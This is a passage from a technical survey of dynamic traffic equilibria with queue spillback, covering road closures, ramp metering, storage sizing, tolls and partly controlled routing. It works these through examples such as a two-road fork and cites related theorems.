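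These results assume that queues take up no space. The hardness carries over to the spillback model, because that model includes networks whose roads are too large to fill. In the same paper, Dahlmeier and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for series-parallel networks that reaches the best eventual travel time if it may exceed the budget slightly. This result does not carry over, because it relies on extra capacity never hurting on such networks. With spillback, extra capacity can hurt. In the two-road example, widening the short road from 0.29 to 0.31 delays the last driver by almost three hours.

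### When demand changes

The main practical objection to these policies is that they remove capacity the city may need later. Dahlmeier and colleagues note that the strategy of Bhaskar and colleagues can require large cuts. The cuts also depend on the volume M, because the quickest flow leaves long roads unused when there is little traffic.

The introduction to the quickest flow used two separate routes, one taking 1 minute with a capacity of 2 units per minute and the other taking 3 minutes with a capacity of 1. For 4 units of traffic, the quickest flow needs only the first route and finishes at minute 3, just as traffic on the second would begin to arrive. The policy therefore closes the second route. If 25 units need to travel the next day, the open route takes 13.5 minutes to deliver them, while both routes together would take 10. The guarantee of 1.58 no longer applies relative to that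 day's optimum, because the planner chose the closure for 4 units.

Closing the short road in the two-road example has the opposite problem, because it helps when traffic is heavy but harms drivers when traffic is light. At an inflow of 0.6 units per minute or less, the short road would take no time, and the closure forces everyone onto a 2-minute detour. Even at the full inflow of 3, the closure makes the last driver arrive earlier only if the volume exceeds 1.6 units. With a volume of 60 units, the closure delays the arrival of drivers who start in the first 32 seconds, and everyone else arrives earlier.

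A planner can reduce these drawbacks by making the restriction temporary. During rush hour, a traffic light at the end of the short road could cut its green time to just under half the usual amount, which would reduce the outflow capacity from 0.6 to 0.29. It could return to normal afterwards and stay off on quiet days.

Such a light would help even if the planner didn't switch it on until minute 10, when the short road is full and more than 23 units are queueing on the approach road. From then on, getting through the short road would take just over 2 minutes, so drivers at the fork would start taking the long road almost at once. The last driver would arrive at about minute 32 instead of minute 100. The published guarantees assume fixed capacities, so they don't cover a light that changes during the rush hour. The planner would have to calculate the effect for each network separately.

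## Holding traffic back and adding storage

A planner can also limit how fast traffic enters the network, without changing the roads. Correa and colleagues point out that these limits are easier to introduce than limits on every road, and that many motorways already have them as metered ramps. If holding traffic back is not enough, the planner can add more room for queues.

### What a limit on inflow guarantees

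The main theorem of Correa and colleagues concerns the model without spillback. The total rate |y| of the quickest flow can never exceed the inflow r₀. If the two are equal, then

T_f ≤ e/(e − 1) · T_opt,

and no smaller constant works for all networks. If r₀ is larger than |y|, the planner can reduce the inflow to |y| and obtain the guarantee without narrowing any other road.

Like the proof of the efficiency guarantee, this proof bounds the delay using the queues that the last driver would find. The bound here is their total volume divided by r₀. In the two-road example with unlimited storage, it equals 1.2/3 = 0.4 minutes, which is the exact delay. Correa and colleagues show that these queues never hold more than r₀ · T_f/e units in total, which proves the theorem.

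The journal version adds that the bound depends on the number of roads in the longest route. The form of this dependence comes from repeating the last step of the proof for routes of at most n roads. Along such a route, the terms 1 − ℓ'_u/ℓ'_v add up to at most n(1 − a^(1/n)), where a is the arrival rate as a fraction of the inflow. A phase's delay share is therefore at most a · n(1 − a^(1/n)), whose largest value is (n/(n + 1))^(n+1). The price of anarchy is then at most 4/3 for n = 1, 1.42 for n = 2 and 1.54 for n = 10.

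Controlling the inflow does not stop drivers from choosing bad routes. Correa and colleagues give an example with two junctions, u and v, in which 2 units of traffic enter at a rate of 1 per minute:

| Road | Transit time (minutes) | Capacity (units per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| source to u | 0 | 0.5 |
| u to v | 0 | 1 |
| v to destination | 0 | 0.5 |
| source to v | 1 | 1 |
| u to destination | 1 | 1 |

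The quickest flow sends half the traffic through u and half through v, leaves the road from u to v unused, and finishes at minute 3. Selfish drivers use that road, and the last one arrives at minute 4. Lowering the inflow to any rate between 0.5 and 1 doesn't change this arrival time, because all traffic still takes the last road from v. Closing the road from u to v reduces the completion time to 3 minutes.

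### Can less inflow mean an earlier finish?

Correa's counterexample shows that on some networks without spillback, a lower inflow makes the last arrival earlier, so a planner can finish sooner by holding traffic back. This disproves the monotonicity conjecture, which claimed that a higher inflow never delays the last arrival.

Chen and colleagues proved the conjecture for the networks that are immune to Braess's paradox, including cases where the inflow rises in steps. The two-road graph is one of these networks.

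The monotonicity conjecture was meant to extend the bound of 1.58 to all networks, but Correa and colleagues also suggested another way. It would be enough to show that no driver in equilibrium ever spends T_opt or longer on the trip. One could then add a hypothetical road from the source to the destination, with a transit time just below T_opt and a capacity of r₀ − |y|. The quickest flow would use this road to take in the whole inflow, while selfish drivers would ignore it. The theorem would apply to the enlarged network, and its bound would carry over to the original one. The conjecture's failure doesn't by itself rule out this approach.

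### What carries over to spillback

Israel and Sering asked whether the results of Correa and colleagues hold with spillback. No published work appears to answer this, but parts of the answer follow from the existing proofs.

The inflow theorem also holds here with the weaker bound ce/(ce − 1), because the relaxed derivation of the efficiency guarantee only requires the quickest flow to use the whole inflow. The planner must determine c after limiting the inflow, with all other roads at their original capacities. The proof still has the gap for shrinking queues.

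The refinement for short routes carries over under the same condition. It replaces 1/e by (n/(n + 1))^(n+1), which lowers the threshold:

| Roads in the longest route | c must exceed | Bound for c = 1 | Bound for c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.42 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 3.34 |
| no limit | 0.37 | 1.58 | 3.78 |

The bound on the price of anarchy falls from 12.5 to 3.9 for a 60/40 fork after a single approach road, where the capacities guarantee c ≥ 0.4. The two-road example still gets no bound, because its factor of 0.2 is below 0.30.

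The bound of 4/3 for separate parallel routes also holds with spillback, however low the factors are. If the first stretch of a route has a capacity of 3 and the second has a capacity of 0.3 and little storage, the factor between them can fall to 0.1. But everyone in the queue has to pass the second stretch anyway, so it makes no difference to them which side of the junction they wait on.

The counterexample to monotonicity also applies to the spillback model, since that model includes networks whose roads are too large to fill. The alternative approach fails with spillback, because in the two-road example the last driver's trip takes 80 minutes and T_opt is only 21.6.

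### A better factor without faster traffic

In the two-road example, the planner can limit the inflow to the fork by reducing the outflow capacity of the approach road e1. The surplus traffic waits on e1, which has unlimited storage. The following figures are for 60 units:

| Capacity of e1 | Spillback factor | Equilibrium (minutes) | Quickest flow at this capacity (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
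| 3 | 0.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 41.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 60.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

At a capacity of 1.5, the network already meets the condition c > 1/e, and at 0.6 there is no spillback. But the last driver arrives at minute 100 in every case, because all drivers still want the short road, which delivers 0.6 units per minute whether they queue in front of it or further back. The ratio improves only because the best possible flow gets slower.

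The planner can likewise limit the inflow to any network to the smallest capacity of any of its roads. No queue can then form beyond the entrance, so every spillback factor is 1. This enforces c > 1/e, but it may leave most of the network unused.

A high spillback factor is useful only if the restricted network can still carry a flow close to the original optimum, so a planner should also check what share s of the original planned rate the limit allows. The planner can send the quickest flow's traffic along the same routes at s times the original rates. By the estimate used for road closures, the restricted optimum then takes at most 1/s times as long as the original. In the last row of the table, s is 0.2, so the bound is 5, and the true factor is 4.6.

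### When holding traffic back helps

Metering helps when a queue blocks drivers who don't need the congested road. Suppose two roads meet at a junction, and traffic enters each at its full capacity for 20 minutes. The west road brings 2 units per minute, all bound for destination B, and the side road brings 1.5 units per minute, all bound for destination A. The road to B has ample capacity, but the road to A can carry only 1 unit per minute and has room for 0.5 units. Transit times are 0.

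The road to A is full after one minute. The junction then has a spillback factor of 1/1.5 = 2/3, which also applies to the west road and cuts its outflow to 1.33 units per minute. The last driver to B arrives at minute 29.5 and the last driver to A at minute 30.

If the planner limits the side road to 1 unit per minute, the road to A never fills and the west road flows freely. The last driver to B now arrives at minute 20, while the last driver to A still arrives at minute 30, and nobody arrives later than before. Total queueing time falls from about 330 to 150 unit-minutes. The side road needs room for a queue of 10 units, barely more than would form there without the limit.

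This works because the planner can hold back the traffic for A separately. It fails in the earlier example where the two roads after the fork lead to different destinations but all drivers share one approach road. Of the 3 units per minute, 0.7 are bound for the short road, which can carry 0.6. Limiting the whole approach to 2.57 units per minute raises the factor from 0.86 to 1, but the last of 60 units arrives at minute 25.3 instead of 24.3. If the planner could hold back only the drivers bound for the short road, the others would all arrive by minute 22.

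Gating, also called perimeter control, uses traffic lights around a congested city district to hold vehicles outside while those inside leave. It relies on a relation between the number of vehicles in a district and the rate at which they complete their trips. Beyond a certain number of vehicles, adding more lowers that rate. Geroliminis and Daganzo (2008), in *Existence of Urban-Scale Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams*, found a stable relation of this kind in Yokohama, using data from fixed detectors and taxis.

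Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues (2012), in *Exploiting the Fundamental Diagram of Urban Networks for Feedback-Based Gating*, tested the idea in a simulation of the Greek city of Chania. Their controller measured congestion in the protected area and adjusted the lights upstream to keep it near the level at which the most traffic gets through. Average delay fell and average speed rose, even counting the vehicles held at the gates.

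In autumn 2000, Minnesota tested ramp metering by switching off about 430 meters around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. The consultancy Cambridge Systematics (2001) reported in its *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* that, with the meters off, motorways carried 9% less traffic and travel times on them rose by 22%.

The spillback model leaves out part of this benefit. In the model, a jammed road with a clear exit still discharges at full capacity, whereas real motorways often lose some capacity once traffic breaks down at a merge. The model also assumes unlimited room for the held traffic, but a real queue at a gate can grow back into another junction, in which case metering only moves the spillback.

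### How much room the short road needs

Dahlmeier and colleagues note that, without spillback, reducing the inflow has the same effect on travel times as increasing every road's capacity in proportion. With spillback, this holds if every road's storage also increases in proportion. Reducing the inflow is thus like enlarging the whole network, whereas adding storage enlarges only the roads that need it and allows the full inflow to continue.

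In the two-road example with unlimited storage, the queue on the short road stops growing at 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 units, when drivers start to use the long road. A short road that can hold more than 1.2 units therefore never fills, so the spillback factor is always 1 and the last of the 60 units arrives at minute 22 instead of minute 100.

Raising the storage from 0.6 to 1.1 units has no effect on the completion time, because a driver still gets through the road in 1.83 minutes even when it is full. Raising it to 1.3 saves 78 minutes. Narrowing the exit has a similar threshold, but narrowing it too little makes traffic much slower. Adding too little storage does no harm here, so the planner can add it in stages and include a generous margin.

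More generally, if the alternative has enough spare capacity, a road needs storage of more than ν⁻ · D, where D is again the time the alternative takes. In the network that Sering and Vargas Koch used to introduce their model, the widened short road would need room for more than 2 · 7 = 14 units instead of 8. With that much storage, 60 units take 28 minutes instead of 32, if the long road can carry the remaining traffic.

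Adding or removing a lane along the whole road does not help here, because σ/ν⁻ stays the same. Adding room for waiting vehicles without widening the exit does help, for example through extra queueing lanes that merge before the exit.

### Sizing storage for a whole network

The planner can find sufficient storage for every road by computing the equilibrium without spillback. When a driver enters a road, all traffic already on it must leave before that driver does, at a rate of at most ν⁻. The load therefore cannot exceed ν⁻ times the driver's time on the road. It is enough that

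σ_e > ν⁻_e · (the longest time any driver would need to cross edge e without spillback),

provided that the inflow capacities are large enough never to hold traffic back. The storage must also satisfy the model's usual condition σ_e > ν⁺_e · τ_e.

This rule prevents spillback in every equilibrium. Drivers who start later don't affect earlier ones, so we can check drivers in order of starting time. As long as nobody has met a full road, travel times match those in the model without spillback, which are unique. The storage is therefore sufficient for the next drivers too, so no driver can be the first to meet a full road. Israel and Sering do not state this argument, which combines the model's rules with the uniqueness result of Olver and colleagues.

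Extra storage also leaves the quickest flow unchanged, so if the network is saturated, enough storage guarantees a completion time of at most 1.58 times the optimum. If the network isn't saturated, the planner can first limit the inflow to |y|, as in the theorem of Correa and colleagues, then size the storage for that inflow. A planner who can build unlimited storage can enforce c = 1 and keep the completion time within a fixed multiple of the original optimum. This does not settle the harder question of what a planner can achieve with capacity limits alone.

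### Where storage stops helping

The required storage can be large when the alternatives cannot carry the remaining traffic. Suppose the long road in the two-road example has a capacity of 1.8 instead of 2.4. After drivers start using both roads, 3 units per minute still arrive, but only 2.4 can leave the two roads combined. The waits keep growing, and the last driver would need 6.9 minutes on either road. The short road then needs room for 4.1 units instead of 1.2. For twice the volume, it would need room for about 7.1. If the overload continues indefinitely, no fixed amount of storage is enough.

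The requirement also grows if gaps take time to travel back through a queue, as in Vargas Koch's refined model. If they take half a minute on the short road, 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 units of its space are always on their way back and unavailable to new traffic, so the road needs room for 1.5 units.

Extra storage can even delay the last arrival. In Israel and Sering's network where spillback speeds up completion, drivers start using detour C once the last stretch of the main road has room for more than 0.5 units. The network then behaves as it would without spillback, and the last of 60 units arrives two thirds of a minute later. Before adding storage, the planner should therefore recompute the equilibrium for the whole network, including the detours that drivers will start or stop using.

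## Charging tolls

A toll changes which road drivers prefer without reducing the short road's capacity. Tolls are convenient to measure in minutes. If drivers would pay 20 cents to save a minute, a 30-cent charge is a toll of 1.5 minutes. Each driver then picks the route with the lowest sum of travel time and tolls.

### A constant toll on the short road

Suppose every driver who enters the short road in the two-road example pays a toll of p minutes. Drivers begin to take the long road when the wait on the short road reaches 2 − p minutes, because either choice then costs 2 minutes. The short road is full when the wait reaches 1 minute, so a toll below 1 minute has no effect because the road fills before anyone switches.

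With a toll p between 1 and 2, drivers start switching to the long road while the short road still has space. The short road's queue stops growing at 0.6 · (2 − p) units, the other 2.4 units per minute take the long road, and no traffic backs up onto the approach. The last driver starts at minute 20 and arrives at minute 22.

| Toll (minutes) | Spillback factor at the fork | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
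| below 1 | 0.2 | 100 |
| exactly 1 | between 0.2 and 1 | between 22 and 100 |
| above 1, up to 2 | 1 | 22 |
| 3 | 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 |
| 7 or more | 1 | 27 |

A toll above 2 minutes wastes part of the short road's capacity, because drivers avoid that road until the queue on the long road makes up for the difference. At 7 minutes or more, nobody uses the short road, so the toll has the same effect as closing it. A planner who is unsure of the numbers should err on the high side, because a toll slightly below 1 minute adds 78 minutes of delay, whereas one that is a minute too high adds one minute.

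In general, the toll has to exceed D − σ/ν⁻, the time on the alternative minus the time to get through the short road when it is full. In the widened network of Sering and Vargas Koch, these times are 7 and 4 minutes, so a toll just above 3 prevents spillback. The last of 60 units then arrives at minute 28 instead of minute 32, provided the long road can carry the rest of the traffic.

Any toll between 1 and 2 leaves drivers with the same total cost, counting both tolls and time. Once both roads are in use, everyone's cost is 2 minutes, and a higher toll only shortens the wait. At a toll of 2 the queue disappears, and the 12 units that use the short road pay 24 unit-minutes in tolls. They would lose about as much by waiting if the road had unlimited storage and no toll, but the planner can spend the toll revenue, unlike the lost time.

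A toll also works after the jam has formed. If the planner introduces a toll of 1.5 minutes at minute 10, the last driver arrives at about minute 30. If the planner instead switches on the traffic light from the discussion of narrowing roads at minute 10, the last driver arrives at minute 32, later than with the toll because the light also reduces the short road's capacity.

### Tolls for any target flow

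On larger networks, a planner can start from the desired traffic and work out tolls that make drivers content with it. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, give a construction for identical drivers with one destination, which adapts an older method for static traffic:

1. Fix the target flow and work out how long each road takes at each moment in it.
2. For each junction v and time t, let the potential π_v(t) be the longest time that any route from v to the destination takes when a driver leaves at t.
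3. On a road from v to w that a driver enters at time t and leaves at time t′, charge π_v(t) − (t′ − t) − π_w(t′).

No toll is negative, because π_v(t) is at least the time it takes to use this road and then the slowest route from w. Along any route from v, the potentials of the intermediate junctions cancel, so travel time and tolls add up to π_v(t). No driver can therefore gain by switching routes, and the target is an equilibrium. Graf and his co-authors call such tolls cost-balancing.

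The five-road network that Correa and colleagues used to show the limits of inflow control is a simple test of the toll formula. Its quickest flow leaves the link from junction u to junction v unused. The potential is 1 at the source and at u, and 0 at v and at the destination, so the formula gives a toll of 1 minute on the link and 0 on every other road. With these tolls, the last driver can arrive at minute 3, as early as if the planner had closed the link, and nobody in the target flow pays a toll.

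The theorem requires that the target end after a finite time, that no traffic leave the destination again, and that every road's travel time lie between a positive minimum and a finite maximum. Because of the minimum, a driver can go round a loop only finitely many times before the traffic ends, so a longest route exists. The two-road and five-road examples have roads that take no time, but they contain no loops, so they have finitely many routes and the argument still works.

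In a network with loops, the longest route may be to drive in circles until the traffic is over. The tolls then make every sensible route as costly as that one, which is impractical. Tolls charged only on roads used to capacity, described below, avoid this problem.

### A target without queues

The planner can prevent spillback by choosing a target in which no queue ever forms. Suppose the static flow y behind the quickest flow uses the whole inflow r₀. If the planner always divides the entering traffic over the routes in the proportions of y, no road receives traffic faster than it can discharge it. Each road's load is then at most ν⁺ · τ, which the model assumes to be less than the road's storage, so no road fills and every spillback factor is 1.

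The last driver enters at time M/r₀ and may have to take the longest route in use, so this target finishes at

M/r₀ + τ_max,

where τ_max is that route's transit time. The formula for the quickest flow, M = r₀ · T_opt − Σ y_p · τ_p, can be rearranged into T_opt = M/r₀ + τ_avg, where τ_avg is the average transit time of the routes, weighted by their rates. The target is therefore slower than the optimum by τ_max − τ_avg. In the two-road example the average is 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 minutes, which gives 22 minutes instead of 21.6.

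This loss does not grow with the volume. For 600 units, the target takes 202 minutes and the optimum 201.6. The loss can be a larger share of the finishing time when the volume is small, but the target never takes more than twice as long as the optimum, because both M/r₀ and τ_max are at most T_opt. If y uses only part of the inflow, the planner can hold the surplus back at the source. The finishing time is then M/|y| + τ_max, and the loss is again the longest transit time minus the average.

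The loss arises because some of the last drivers take the longest route when a queue on a shorter one would have delayed them less. A toll that changes over time can correct this. If the toll on the short road is 2 until minute 19.6 and 0 afterwards, all later drivers take the short road, and the last one arrives at minute 21.6, which is the optimum. But the short road then fills at minute 19.85, and the spillback factor is 0.2 for the next 45 seconds. If the planner removes the toll at minute 19.75 instead, the road becomes full just as the last driver reaches it. The factor then stays at 1, and the last driver arrives at minute 21.75.

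The two models named as examples for the toll construction are the Vickrey queue and a model in which a road's travel time grows linearly with the traffic on it. Neither includes spillback, so the construction must be checked for networks where roads can block each other. The extension is not in the published work, but it is straightforward for a target flow in which no road is ever full. The blocking rules apply only when a road has reached a limit, so the target is also a valid flow in the spillback model, with the same travel times. An equilibrium requires only that no single driver can gain by switching routes while all others keep theirs. One infinitely small driver cannot fill a road, so a driver who switched would face the travel times that the planner used to calculate the tolls.

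If the target has no queues, travel times never change, so constant tolls are enough on a network without loops. A target with full roads would require a proof that travel times still vary continuously, because the time on each road would also depend on the roads ahead.

This shows that the target is one possible equilibrium. The argument applies to one driver deviating at a time, so it does not cover cases where many drivers deviate from the target together.

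### Drivers who value time differently

A 30-cent toll is worth fewer minutes to a driver in a hurry. Graf et al. illustrate the difficulty with two parallel roads that take 1 and 2 minutes, a target of half the traffic on each, and two groups of drivers, one of which would pay more than the other to save a minute. While the hurried group makes up more than half of the traffic, some of them must take the slow road, so the toll on the fast road has to equal what they would pay to save a minute. When their share drops below half, some of the other drivers must take the fast road, so the toll must fall at once to what those drivers would pay.

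No toll can balance costs for both groups at once. The tolls support the target if as many hurried drivers as possible take the fast road, but no toll can support it if both groups use both roads at the same time.

Graf and colleagues prove that suitable tolls exist for any number of groups that share one destination. If every road takes a positive time to travel, tolls can implement a target of finite duration exactly when it sends no traffic out of the destination. The proof obtains the tolls from an infinite-dimensional optimisation problem but gives no method for computing them. Whether simple tolls, such as piecewise constant ones, always suffice for mixed groups is also open.

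Spillback can return if drivers value time differently and the planner sets the toll for the average driver. In the two-road example, suppose the toll is worth 1.5 minutes to most drivers, but 30% of them value time twice as highly, so it is worth only 0.75 minutes to them. Even when the short road is full, its time and toll together amount to 1.75 minutes for these drivers, less than the long road, so they still choose it. They arrive at 0.9 units per minute and the road can admit only 0.6, so the spillback factor falls to 2/3 and the last driver arrives after minute 31.

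Doubling the toll restores a factor of 1 and a completion time of 22 minutes. If the hurried drivers made up less than a fifth of the traffic, they could not fill the road on their own, and the original toll would be enough. So the planner has to set the toll according to the most hurried group large enough to fill the road.

### Several destinations

In a dynamic network with several destinations, tolls may be unable to produce the traffic pattern with the least total travel time. In static models, tolls can always make that pattern an equilibrium. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2025), in *Are System Optimal Dynamic Flows Implementable by Tolls?*, prove that this remains true for flows over time with one destination, under conditions that the Vickrey queue satisfies. They also construct a network with five groups of drivers, each with its own origin and destination, in which no tolls can make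 that pattern an equilibrium.

In this network, a very good traffic pattern requires the first group to drive past its own destination and once around a loop. This group causes a queue that delays a second group by two minutes, which lets a third group get through a shared road first. Without this delay, either the second or the third group runs into one of two long streams of traffic, each of which already uses the full capacity of a road. The resulting queue cannot clear until that stream ends.

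No toll can make the first group take the loop, because drivers who have reached their destination can stop there for free. The streams can last any length of time M, and under every set of tolls at least one of them loses at least M/4 in total travel time. Since the stream's own travel time can be arbitrarily small, even the best equilibrium that tolls can achieve may be worse than the optimum by any factor.

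The 2026 paper gives a general test for such cases. No tolls implement the target if, with all travel times fixed at their target values, the drivers could lower their total cost by taking other routes without increasing the traffic on any road at any moment. If they could not, some tolls do implement the target, provided a duality condition holds. It is not known when networks with several destinations satisfy this condition.

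These results exclude spillback but already limit what tolls can do with it, since roads with enough storage never fill.

### One set of tolls, several equilibria

A toll of exactly 1 in the two-road example creates the same tie as a long road that takes exactly 1 minute. The toll implements the good flow, since drivers might reach an equilibrium that finishes at minute 22 with no spillback. It doesn't enforce that flow, because they might all take the short road instead and finish at minute 100.

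A slightly higher toll solves the problem in this network. The problem is harder in other networks, because with tolls several equilibria can exist even without spillback. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) gives an example with constant tolls. Traffic enters at rate 2, and two roads lead to a junction. One takes no time but has a toll of 2 minutes, and the other is free and takes 1 minute. A single road with capacity 1 leads from the junction to the destination, and a queue grows on that road.

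If everyone pays, a driver who starts at minute θ waits θ minutes at the bottleneck, for a total cost of 2 + θ. On the free road, this driver would reach the bottleneck a minute later and wait θ + 1 minutes, so the cost would be the same. If nobody pays, the queue starts a minute later, and this driver's cost is only 1 + θ. From minute 1 on, a driver who paid the toll would save a minute of driving and a minute of waiting, which together equal the toll.

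Both patterns are equilibria, although one costs every driver a minute more. In that pattern, drivers pay only because others do and would otherwise get ahead of them in the queue. Splitting traffic evenly between the roads throughout is not an equilibrium. For 60 units of traffic, the more expensive pattern finishes at minute 60 and the cheaper one at minute 61, so a planner who wants traffic to finish early would disagree with the drivers about which is better.

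With tolls, a later driver can pay to get ahead of an earlier one, so drivers' choices depend on what later drivers will do. The planner can then no longer compute an equilibrium by adding drivers one at a time, as is also the case with several destinations.

In a second example, Rosner and colleagues lower the toll to 1 minute and give the toll road a capacity of 1. In equilibrium, 1.5 of the 2 units of traffic per minute take the toll road in the first phase, 1.2 in the second and 1.07 in the third. The wait on the toll road grows from 1/3 to 4/9 to 13/27 of a minute, and approaches half a minute but never reaches it. At the bottleneck, toll-road drivers meet free-road drivers who started earlier, so the imbalance in each phase causes a smaller one in the next. Without tolls and spillback, such a network would reach its final phase after a finite time.

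The long-run results are more favorable. In *Long-term Behavior of Nash Flows over Time with Tolls*, Graf and colleagues prove that if tolls are constant and the inflow is strictly below the greatest rate the network can carry, queues stay bounded in every equilibrium and approach the set of steady states, in which queues no longer change. A linear program describes these states. It minimizes the total of transit times and tolls across the inflow, subject to the roads' capacities, and the dual variables of the capacity constraints are the steady waiting times.

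A planner can use this to choose tolls. By the standard theory of linear programs, if some cheapest way of carrying the inflow leaves spare capacity on every road, all these prices are 0, so the queues in every equilibrium shrink towards zero. But this result describes only the long run, and the theorem assumes unlimited storage. On a network with small roads, early queues might cause spillback long before traffic settles.

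### Tolling lanes separately

Frascaria and Olver (2019), in *Algorithms for flows over time with scheduling costs*, looked for a way to rule out unwanted equilibria. In their model, drivers also choose when to start, and dislike arriving too early or too late. The optimal flow minimises the average of travel cost and this scheduling cost, and has no queues on the roads.

Their tolls come from the dual of a linear program, which assigns a value π_v(θ) to being at junction v at time θ. If α is the cost of a minute of travel, the toll on a road from v to w with transit time τ is

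π_w(θ + τ) − π_v(θ) − α · τ,

or 0 if this is negative. The toll is positive only when traffic uses the road's whole capacity. Every driver then has the same total cost, and no driver could do better even if all the roads were empty.

The construction also covers drivers who enter at a fixed rate and want to arrive early. The tolls then implement an earliest arrival flow, which has delivered as much traffic as possible at every moment. In the two-road example, this flow finishes at minute 21.6. But on some networks its description is exponentially long, so the tolls might have to change very many times.

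Frascaria and Olver point out that even these tolls may only implement the optimum, meaning that the optimum is an equilibrium but others may exist. In their example, drivers at a junction choose between a short road with capacity 1 and a road that takes a minute longer. When more than 1 unit of traffic arrives per minute, the optimum fills the short road and sends the rest the long way, which requires a toll equivalent to 1 minute on the short road. But that toll makes drivers indifferent between the two roads, so they may all take the longer one and leave the short one empty.

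The same can happen in the two-road example if the long road has its original capacity of 3 and the toll is exactly 2. A toll of 1.9 avoids this, because drivers then use the short road until the wait there is 0.1 minutes. Frascaria and Olver cannot lower their toll this way, because their target allows no queue.

Frascaria and Olver's solution is to divide each road into lanes whose widths can change over time, and to set a separate toll for each lane. The planner opens just enough width at the normal toll for the planned traffic and makes the remaining lanes too expensive to use. In the example, the longer road then has affordable space only for the drivers who are supposed to take it, so the others must use the short road. They prove that any equilibrium in which no road ever receives more than its planned rate is the optimal flow.

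They concede that such a scheme is far from realistic. They leave open whether a more plausible one could enforce the optimum, and whether tolling lanes on a few selected roads would be enough.

With spillback, lane tolls can even create a bad equilibrium if they limit traffic in the wrong place. Suppose the open lane of the short road has a toll of 2 and admits at most 0.6 units per minute at its entrance. All drivers may then head for this lane. They queue on the approach road, where drivers have to wait whichever road they choose, and the total cost from the fork, including any toll, is 2 minutes on either road. The spillback factor is 0.2, and the last driver arrives at minute 100.

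If the limit is at the lane's exit and there is some room in front of it, the queue forms inside the lane. Using the lane then takes more than 2 minutes, so drivers start choosing the long road and the bad equilibrium disappears. A toll of 2.1 also removes this equilibrium, even with the limit at the entrance, and the last driver then arrives at minute 22.1. These figures come from applying the model's junction rules, and no published theorem covers lane tolls with spillback.

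### Tolls and the 1/e condition

In the two-road example, a constant toll above 1 and below 2 keeps the spillback factor at 1 in every equilibrium. Nobody appears to have proved that tolls can keep c above 1/e in every equilibrium of a general network, even for identical drivers with one destination.

The argument for sizing storage does not fill this gap, because it assumes that later drivers never affect earlier ones and that travel times without spillback are unique. Both assumptions can fail with tolls. A future jam might influence earlier drivers' choices in a way that helps cause the jam. The lower bound on c from the capacities still holds whatever drivers choose, so if it exceeds 1/e, no toll can reduce c to 1/e.

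Even if a planner could enforce c > 1/e with tolls, the bound on the price of anarchy would not follow. Its proof assumes that the last driver could not have arrived earlier by another route, whereas a driver who avoids a toll may arrive later by choice. The first step of the proof can be repaired. Suppose the last driver to arrive would face a total wait of Q_p and total tolls of P_p on route p. Since no route would have been cheaper,

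T_f ≤ M/r₀ + τ_p + Q_p + P_p.

Averaging over the routes of the quickest flow, weighted by their rates, gives

T_f − T_opt ≤ the average of Q_p + P_p,

provided the quickest flow uses the whole inflow. With a toll of 2 in the two-road example, a fifth of the planned traffic pays 2 minutes and nobody waits, so the bound is 0.4 minutes, which is the exact delay. Tolls that kept every equilibrium free of queues would thus delay completion by at most the average toll on the planned routes.

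When queues do form, the planner also needs a bound on the waits. Israel and Sering derived one by tracking how arrival times increase from one driver to the next along each road, which works only if nobody overtakes. Graf and colleagues get a similar description for constant tolls by measuring time at the destination. They use the latest time a driver can leave each junction and still keep arrival time plus remaining tolls within a given limit. Their equations might be a starting point for a bound with tolls, but they do not yet include spillback factors.

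## Routing part of the traffic directly

Tolls leave the choice of route to the drivers. A planner can sometimes also choose routes for some drivers, such as those in a delivery fleet or those who follow a navigation service's directions. Let α be the share of traffic that the planner controls. The planner commits to routes for this share, and everyone else then takes the quickest route.

### The two-road example with a controlled share

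Suppose the planner sends all controlled drivers down the long road. The other 3(1 − α) units per minute still take the short road, which never takes them more than 1 minute. If they exceed 0.6 units per minute, the short road fills. As in the example with several destinations, the approach road can then discharge traffic only as fast as the short road admits its part. If the approach discharges at rate f, then (1 − α) · f = 0.6, and the spillback factor at the fork is

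c = 0.6 / (3(1 − α)).

The following figures for 60 units come from applying the model's rules to the example, not from published work:

| Controlled share α | Spillback factor | Completion time | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 76 | 3.5 |
| 0.46 | 0.37 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 51 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 31 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 22 | 1.02 |

The factor exceeds 1/e once α is above 0.46, and spillback disappears when α reaches 0.8. Between these two values of α, each additional percentage point of control makes the last driver arrive about a minute earlier. The efficiency guarantee doesn't apply whether or not the factor exceeds 1/e, because Israel and Sering proved it for equilibria in which all drivers take quickest routes, and the controlled drivers don't take them.

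No other choice of routes does much better. The selfish drivers bring 60(1 − α) units to a road that discharges 0.6 per minute, so the last of them cannot arrive before minute 100(1 − α), however the planner routes the rest. At α = 0.8, the planner can reach the optimum of 21.6 minutes by letting the controlled drivers take the short road from minute 19.6. If the planner controls more than that, it should still send only 2.4 units per minute down the long road, because sending everyone that way would have the same effect as closing the short road.

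Directions also work after the jam has formed, provided they reach drivers who are already queueing. If the planner takes control of 80% of drivers at minute 10, the last driver arrives at about minute 30, as with a toll introduced at minute 10.

Controlled vehicles cannot replace a narrower road. *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows* (2015) describes the capacity cut of Bhaskar and colleagues as a network manager using up capacity by routing some flow ahead of everyone else. In the two-road example, a planner could fill half of the short road's capacity with controlled vehicles, but unlike a narrower exit, this doesn't make the full road slower to cross, so the selfish drivers keep coming.

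### Getting drivers to comply

Controlled drivers would have a shorter trip if they ignored the planner, and they would save the most time when the scheme works best. At α = 0.5, the short road takes 1 minute from the fork and the long road takes 2, so a driver who disobeys saves 1 minute. At α = 0.8, the short road has no queue, and disobeying saves 2 minutes.

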